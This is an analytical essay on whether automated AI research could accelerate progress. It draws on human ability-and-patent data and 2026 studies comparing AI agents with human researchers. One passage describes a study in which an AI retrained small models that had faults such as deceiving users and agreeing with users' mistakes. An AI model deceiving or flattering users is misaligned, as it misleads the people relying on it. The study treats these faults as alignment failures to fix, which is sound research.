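Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made an earlier case for rapid improvement in his essay *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He thinks the returns a mind gets from reinvesting its work in making itself smarter are high enough for a fast takeoff. Much of his evidence comes from human evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew several-fold over a few million years, although brain tissue uses a lot of energy. Yudkowsky argues that natural selection would not have kept favoring larger brains if each increase had brought sharply smaller benefits.

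The argument is about species, and the benefits are survival and children, not discoveries. A slightly cleverer ancestor might have gained mainly by outwitting its neighbours, and we could infer little from that about how many more theorems or patents a cleverer person produces today.

Yudkowsky has also cited a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, beat tens of thousands of people who voted on each move. The game suggests that one excellent mind can be worth more than any number of ordinary ones. But it was a single game, Kasparov was the most famous player alive, and voting is a poor way to combine people's ideas, whereas a research team can divide up the work.

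Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a more limited claim in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposed that economists should consider the marginal returns to intelligence as well as to labour and land, meaning what extra intelligence adds when other things stay the same. When intelligence is plentiful, he expects other factors to become the bottleneck, such as slow cell experiments, scarce data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and habits that slow people down, and the limits set by physics. Even so, he thinks AI could speed up biology about tenfold and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

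Amodei draws his evidence from the history of biology. He thinks a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drive much of its progress. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people more than once, which he takes as a sign of skill rather than luck. He also notes that some discoveries could have come years earlier. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn it into a tool.

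Repeated success suggests skill, but the evidence is weakened because one success makes the next more likely. Studying only successful scientists also leaves out equally able ones who spent their careers on ideas that failed. And if a discovery could have been made 25 years earlier, it may have depended more on someone looking in the right place than on someone being cleverer.

### Lower estimates

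The main sceptics question how much progress comes from research labour. Forecasters summarise this with r, the number of times the value of AI labour doubles each time total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, and chips and other inputs don't limit progress, AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. If r is below 1, improvement slows down.

Kokotajlo and Lifland get an r of about 4 by assuming that the best researcher, once automated, produces five times the progress of the median one, and that getting from one to the other takes 1.5 times the total research effort. We can reverse their calculation to find the gap in quality that other estimates of r imply.

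| Estimate of r | Whose | Implied gap between best and median researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Kokotajlo and Lifland | 5 times |
| 2 | Tom Davidson, an economic modeller, in 2022 | 2.2 times |
| 1.2 | Davidson, a later estimate | 1.6 times |
| 1 or less | Researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute | 1.5 times or less |

Davidson and Epoch AI did not estimate that gap, and someone could reach a low r by doubting the 1.5 instead. But the table shows how much the forecasters disagree on the point relevant here.

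Davidson mainly measures how much less computing power newer algorithms need to match older results. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this misses abilities that older methods would never have reached. They say that Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, could study for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. They may be right, but chess programs search millions of positions a second, and it's unclear whether AI systems could use anything similar in research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* also uses totals, with no figure for the best researchers. It compares how fast AI software improves with how fast research effort grows, and concludes that software probably improves faster, so progress would accelerate. It expects limited chips and the months it takes to train each new system to slow the process.

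Epoch AI's researchers think r is probably near or below 1 once we count the need for experiments and data, and that an explosion would improve software efficiency less than tenfold before fading. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* adds figures for the wider economy, where private research accounts for about 10 per cent of productivity growth and more equipment per worker for about 50 per cent. Research often depends on equipment as well as people. Unlike the friends' survey, these figures are real economic data, but they cover all industries, so they are weak evidence of how much AI progress would gain from better researchers.

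## Can the human pattern be extended to AI researchers beyond human ability?

Extending the human curve in the Finnish data to a system 4 SDs above the top group gives an estimate of 2 to 50 times that group's inventiveness, depending on assumptions that no human data can test. Direct tests of AI systems on research tasks in 2026 are a better guide. In those tests, AI systems often beat experts at improving a measurable score, but they were worse at deciding what to work on.

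### Extending the Finnish curve

Men in Finland's top 5 per cent for cognitive ability average about 2 SDs above the mean, and 4.9 per cent of them have invented something. A person four SDs above that average would have an IQ of about 190. On a normal curve, one person in a billion scores that high, so there should be about eight in the world and probably none in Finland.

Each SD multiplies the share of inventors by 1.9 near the top of the Finnish scale and by 2.7 in the middle. Over 4 SDs, those factors compound to 13 and 53. The table also extends the curve in two other ways. One adds 2.3 percentage points per SD, the absolute gain at the top of the Finnish scale. The other assumes that each SD multiplies a man's underlying output by a constant factor, but he gets a patent only if his output passes a fixed level.

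| Rule for continuing the curve | Share who would invent at 6 SDs | Multiple of the top group's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2.3 points per SD | 14% | 3 |
| Constant factor for output, with a fixed level for patents | 36% | 7 |
| Multiply by 1.9 per SD | 63% | 13 |
| Multiply by 2.7 per SD | 258% | 53 |

The last row is impossible because a group can't have more inventors than members. The data can't show which of the other rows is most accurate. Even at 4 SDs, the level of SMPY's third cohort, the rule with a fixed level predicts a rate of about 15 per cent, and multiplying by 1.9 predicts about 16 per cent. At 6 SDs, they predict 36 and 63 per cent.

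Small differences in the factor per SD also lead to large differences in the result over many SDs. Factors of 1.9 and 2.7 give results that differ 1.4-fold after one SD and 17-fold after eight SDs (170 versus 2,800).

All these figures are multiples of the chance of holding a patent, which is a poor measure of how much someone discovers. If we instead count every patent and multiply by 2.3 per SD, we get a 28-fold gain, or about two patents per man. That total is modest for one-in-a-billion ability because the average includes men who never tried to invent anything.

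Much of the Finnish gain comes from abler men being more likely to become inventors. That part of the gain doesn't apply to an AI system that a company already runs as a researcher. Among Finnish inventors, patents per head rise only about 1.2-fold per SD, or about 2-fold over 4 SDs. The 2-fold figure is probably too low, but it may be closer to the right comparison than 13-fold or 53-fold.

### Why the curve might continue

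The main reason to extend the human pattern to more capable AI researchers is that nobody has found a level of ability above which output stops rising, even among olympiad gold medallists. Among people with equal degrees, higher scorers also produce more, so ability seems to help people do research as well as qualify for it.

It would also be a coincidence, as Greenblatt and Lifland argue, if the gains from greater ability stopped at the top of the human range. The top of that range depends partly on the size of the population, which has no effect on how hard a physics problem is. On a normal curve, the most able of 8 billion people would be about 6.3 SDs above the mean, and the most able of 800 million about 6.0.

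This makes a sudden stop at the human limit unlikely, but it doesn't show how fast inventive output would rise with ability beyond that limit. The gains could shrink gradually above 3 SDs and the Finnish figures would look almost the same. Some limits, such as experiments that take a year to run, also don't depend on ability.

### A score with nobody left to compare

An IQ score only ranks people against one another. An AI system that beat everybody on every question would rank above everyone, which is compatible with an IQ of 200 or 2,000. So "4 SDs above the top group" has no clear meaning for a system beyond the human range.

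One option is to measure ability in a unit that doesn't depend on a human population. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a set of AI research tasks, measures how much chip time a researcher needs to reach a given result. If an expert needs 20 hours of chip time and an AI system needs 10, the system scores 2. That score would mean the same thing even if no person could reach it.

But the measured rate of progress still depends heavily on the unit. Measured by chip time, the skill of the leading AI models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn also scored each model's final result on a scale where a weak solution scores 0 and the best expert's scores 1. On that scale, the same models' scores doubled every 14.6 months. If both trends lasted another year, skill would rise 16-fold measured by chip time and 1.8-fold measured by the quality of the result.

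Using a better unit also breaks the link with the human curve, because nobody knows how many more patents go with a doubling in chip-time efficiency. To restore the link, researchers would have to give the same tasks to several hundred people and then follow their careers. Until someone does, the objection applies to any forecast that uses a curve of human test scores to predict an AI system's output.

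### Advantages that come with a high score

High scorers also tend to get extra teaching, places at better universities, better-equipped laboratories and more capable colleagues. Some of the 2.3-fold rise in patents per SD must come from these advantages. If they account for a quarter of it, on a logarithmic scale, ability alone contributes a factor of about 1.9 per SD, and the gain over 4 SDs falls from 28-fold to 12-fold. If they account for half, the gain over 4 SDs falls to about 5-fold.

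Comparisons between brothers, between olympiad contestants just above and just below a medal cut-off, and between people with equal degrees suggest that the share is not very large. But each comparison removes only some of the advantages. Brothers share parents but may attend different universities, and people with equal degrees may have had very different teachers.

Lack of opportunity can also hide the effect of ability, as it does for able children of poor parents. A developer can give every copy of an AI system the same training and equipment, so in this respect the human figures may understate what ability could do.

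A developer with a fixed stock of chips can't give every AI system more of them. Among human scientists, an able person who gets a post at a leading laboratory usually takes a place that someone else would have had. The measured return to that scientist's ability includes the output that comes with the post, although the laboratory would have produced something with another person in it.

### Private gains and gains to society

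Credit for an invention goes to whoever is first to invent it. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on 14 February 1876, and Bell got the patent. Being first brought Bell and his backers an enormous private return, but the social return, meaning the gain to everyone, may have been small because Gray was close behind.

Suppose two equally able laboratories race to solve each of 100 problems, and each wins 50. If one hires abler people and wins 70 instead, its patents rise by 40 per cent, and a study of individuals would report a strong return to ability. Society still gets 100 inventions, though it gets some of them a few months sooner.

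The committee awards only a handful of Fields Medals every four years, however able mathematicians become. Olympiad gold medallists are 50 times as likely to win one as graduates of the best departments, but that ratio doesn't measure how much more mathematics abler people do.

Research is not only a race to patent the same inventions first. When Denmark doubled its intake of PhD students, the larger cohorts produced more patents in total, so Danish researchers were not just dividing up a fixed number. Danish records can't show whether some of the extra patents came at the expense of inventors in other countries. Society can also gain more than the inventor does, because patents expire and other people can build on the idea long before then. In Finland, the patents of high scorers drew more citations, which suggests that others found them useful, although citations also tend to go to whoever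 published first.

Measuring the social return on a discovery requires knowing how long the next person would have taken to make it, and none of the studies of individuals records this. The gain is small if an abler researcher solves a problem that others would have solved within a year, and large if nobody else would have solved it for 30 years. It seems likely that abler researchers solve more problems of the second kind, but patent counts can't confirm this.

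Within a single AI company, the race for credit matters less because the company doesn't care which of its systems makes a discovery. But copies of a system can duplicate one another's work. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six AI models seven recent papers on language technology and asked for follow-up experiments. Each model worked both alone and as a team of several copies. For one paper, all four of the larger models proposed the same check first, whether alone or as a team.

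### One score for uneven abilities

A single score is useful for people because their reasoning skills tend to go together. A person who does well on puzzles with shapes usually does well with words and numbers too. The skills of AI systems don't go together in the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. By type of task, agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

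If a project needed one task of each of those three kinds, and the outcomes were independent, the agents would finish about 7 per cent of such projects unaided. Raising the highest of the three success rates by 21 points, to 100 per cent, would increase that share to only 9 per cent, while raising the lowest by 21 points would increase it to 13 per cent. Both changes add the same amount to the average score, so the average is a poor guide to how much research gets done. People step in when an agent fails, so real projects succeed more often than this.

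A general score predicts research skill quite well among AI systems. Jaffe and Sherburn compared chip-time efficiency with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number. Two straight lines on a logarithmic scale fit the points closely, with a sharp change in slope at the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Before then, efficiency doubled with every 15.7 points on the index. Since then, it has doubled with every 4.6 points. Extending the old line by 14 points would have predicted less than a 2-fold gain, while the new line gives about 8-fold. This change in slope happened while AI systems were still below the experts.

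Benchmark results may also overstate what AI systems do in ordinary work. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, from June to October, the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could reliably complete inside the company grew much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts implied. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong.

### Research with a score to improve

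Several studies in 2026 compared AI systems directly with human researchers. In each, an AI advantage could come from better ideas, faster work or more attempts, and we need to separate these.

AI systems did best where they could check their progress against a numerical score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 retrain small language models that had faults such as deceiving users or agreeing with users' mistakes. Five copies worked in parallel on each of ten faults for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each attempt took about half an hour of training. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research each had up to eight hours to write a method, which Chen and colleagues then carried out.

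The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had proposed one. The AI systems took 6.4 hours on average to pull ahead. For deception, Anthropic reports that the AI closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20 per cent. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an earlier test in which agents also outperformed people. They had to find ways to train a strong model using only the supervision of a weaker one, another problem with a measurable score.

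Chen and colleagues don't treat their result as a direct comparison of people and AI, because the people couldn't revise their methods after seeing the results. The number of attempts could also account for most of the AI's lead, since the AI made roughly 150 attempts per fault and people contributed about four ideas. If human and AI attempts had been equally good on average and equally variable, the best attempt on each fault would have come from the AI about 97 per cent of the time, and the AI would have won on all seven faults about four times in five. The study is good evidence that many quick attempts with feedback work well, but weak evidence that the AI's typical idea was better.

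Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that started from a human researcher's idea and 30 in which the AI chose its own starting point, and the two sets did about equally well. This is a hint that the human ideas were not much better starting points than the AI's.

Jaffe and Sherburn came closer to isolating quality. In their tests, a person or an AI model only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer did the coding for everyone. Each attempt had one chip and up to 40 hours of its time, so neither fast coding nor extra copies could help. They recruited 24 experts for eight tasks and used their best attempt on each task as the standard. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got 2.3 times as much out of its chip time as that standard (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37).

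The comparison is slightly unfair to the AI, since the human standard is the best of about three people while the model's figure averages six runs. But the model could think far more between experiments than a person could in the same five days. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, think much longer, its efficiency rose by an estimated factor of 1.4, although the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no gain. Some of the model's apparently better judgement may therefore come from fast thinking.

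The tasks also came with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop, and the experts weren't tested without the scoring method. The study also doesn't test how well the model chooses which problems to work on.

None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the human solutions. About 72 per cent of the human solutions combined published methods, 20 per cent tuned a standard recipe and 8 per cent modified an existing component. The tasks seem to reward skilled use of known methods, so they can't show whether people or AI systems are better at inventing new ones.

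### Research without a score

When AI systems have to decide for themselves what would count as progress, they do much worse. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, chose two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and not yet public. They gave an agent running on Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and credits for chips. The teams that wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

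They rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had started from ideas much like the teams' own, but they gave those up after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals, which failed, and concluded that no such signal could work, which one of the human authors called "a huge leap". Each agent spent less than half of its budget for model use.

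Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one paper with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same ways. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders had their own answers in mind and knew that an AI had written the work. But the agents lacked judgement about when a question had a good answer, and they had time and money left over, so a faster system or a larger budget would probably not have helped.

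Using more agents doesn't seem to make up for that either. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature in four areas of computing up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 research proposals. They then measured how closely the proposals resembled the papers people published in the first eight months of 2026. In their ideas, the proposals resembled the human papers only 18 per cent as closely as the human papers resembled one another. Using up to 17 times as many agents did not bring the resemblance close to the human level.

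Judging ideas by their resemblance to human work could penalize a researcher far better than any person, so Zhong and colleagues asked experts to rate proposals without knowing who had written them. The AI proposals that matched no human paper got the worst ratings, so most were weaker ideas rather than overlooked good ones. But the six models in the study included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger models might do better.

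Kanke did use leading models, which proposed 415 small experiments that separate AI systems then carried out. AI judges rated 194 of them as sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. The models' own rankings were of little use for choosing between experiments. A model's first choice matched the judges' favourite 38 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for a random pick, but picking the experiment the model had written down first worked about as well. Kanke did not compare the models with human researchers, and the AI judges may share the models' blind spots.

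Two tests of judgement outside this kind of experiment gave similar results. In Anthropic's test of judging safety research proposals, the best model scored 60 per cent and the human experts scored 77 per cent. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI systems with a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

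In a much larger experiment, more than 900 agents in 35 laboratories ran their own research community for 12 weeks and produced 936 papers. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the work was rigorous but that the agents still needed human guidance. According to a Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), two AI judges scored 202 of the papers against comparable human ones. The AI papers averaged 9.0 out of 10 for experimental rigour and 7.05 for novelty, while the human papers averaged 7.0 and 7.45. The novelty gap is small and is based on AI judges' scores. People chose the broad topics, so the experiment can't show how well the agents would have chosen their own.

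The most favourable claim comes from a system's developers. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that the system writes papers good enough for a leading AI conference to accept, but not to highlight. Automated reviewers are a risky basis for such claims, since Kirgis and colleagues found that one recommended accepting early drafts of papers that human experts later rejected.

People at OpenAI describe a similar division of labour. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) summarises interviews in which staff said that most of the key ideas behind the company's GPT-6 Astra models came from people. Some who worked on the first stage of training had developed solutions with an AI agent, and one credited it with important suggestions. Another thought he was still better at telling which ideas deserved attention but wasn't at all sure that this would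 last.

### What the human data can constrain

Human data show the direction of the effect and its rough size near the human range. Up to about 4 SDs above the mean, higher ability is associated with more inventive output, so a system as able as a 1-in-10,000 person should be expected to do better than an ordinary researcher. An extra SD multiplies patenting by between 1.2 and 2.7, with the lower figure for people who are already inventors. None of the studies found a gain close to 10-fold from one SD.

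These figures can be used to check the forecasters' guesses. The AI Futures Model assumes that the best researcher in a thousand has 3.7 times the research taste of the median one. If the SD of ability among AI researchers is 0.4 times the population's, the best in a thousand is about 1.2 population SDs above the median. That researcher would be about 2.8 times as productive as the median if output rises 2.3-fold per SD, and about 1.3 times as productive if it rises 1.2-fold. So measured ability probably can't explain the whole gap. The rest would have to come from things the tests miss, such as experience, drive or taste itself, or from luck that the forecasters' friends mistook for skill.

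We can't learn from human data where an AI system belongs on the scale, how steep the curve is beyond 4 SDs, or how much of an abler researcher's extra output would be new to the world. We also can't learn how fast AI systems will improve, which makes a large difference to the forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own measure of AI progress into the AI Futures Model, the chance that better taste alone would make progress speed up rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations and warn that they would be too high if skills outside their tests, such as choosing problems, improve more slowly.
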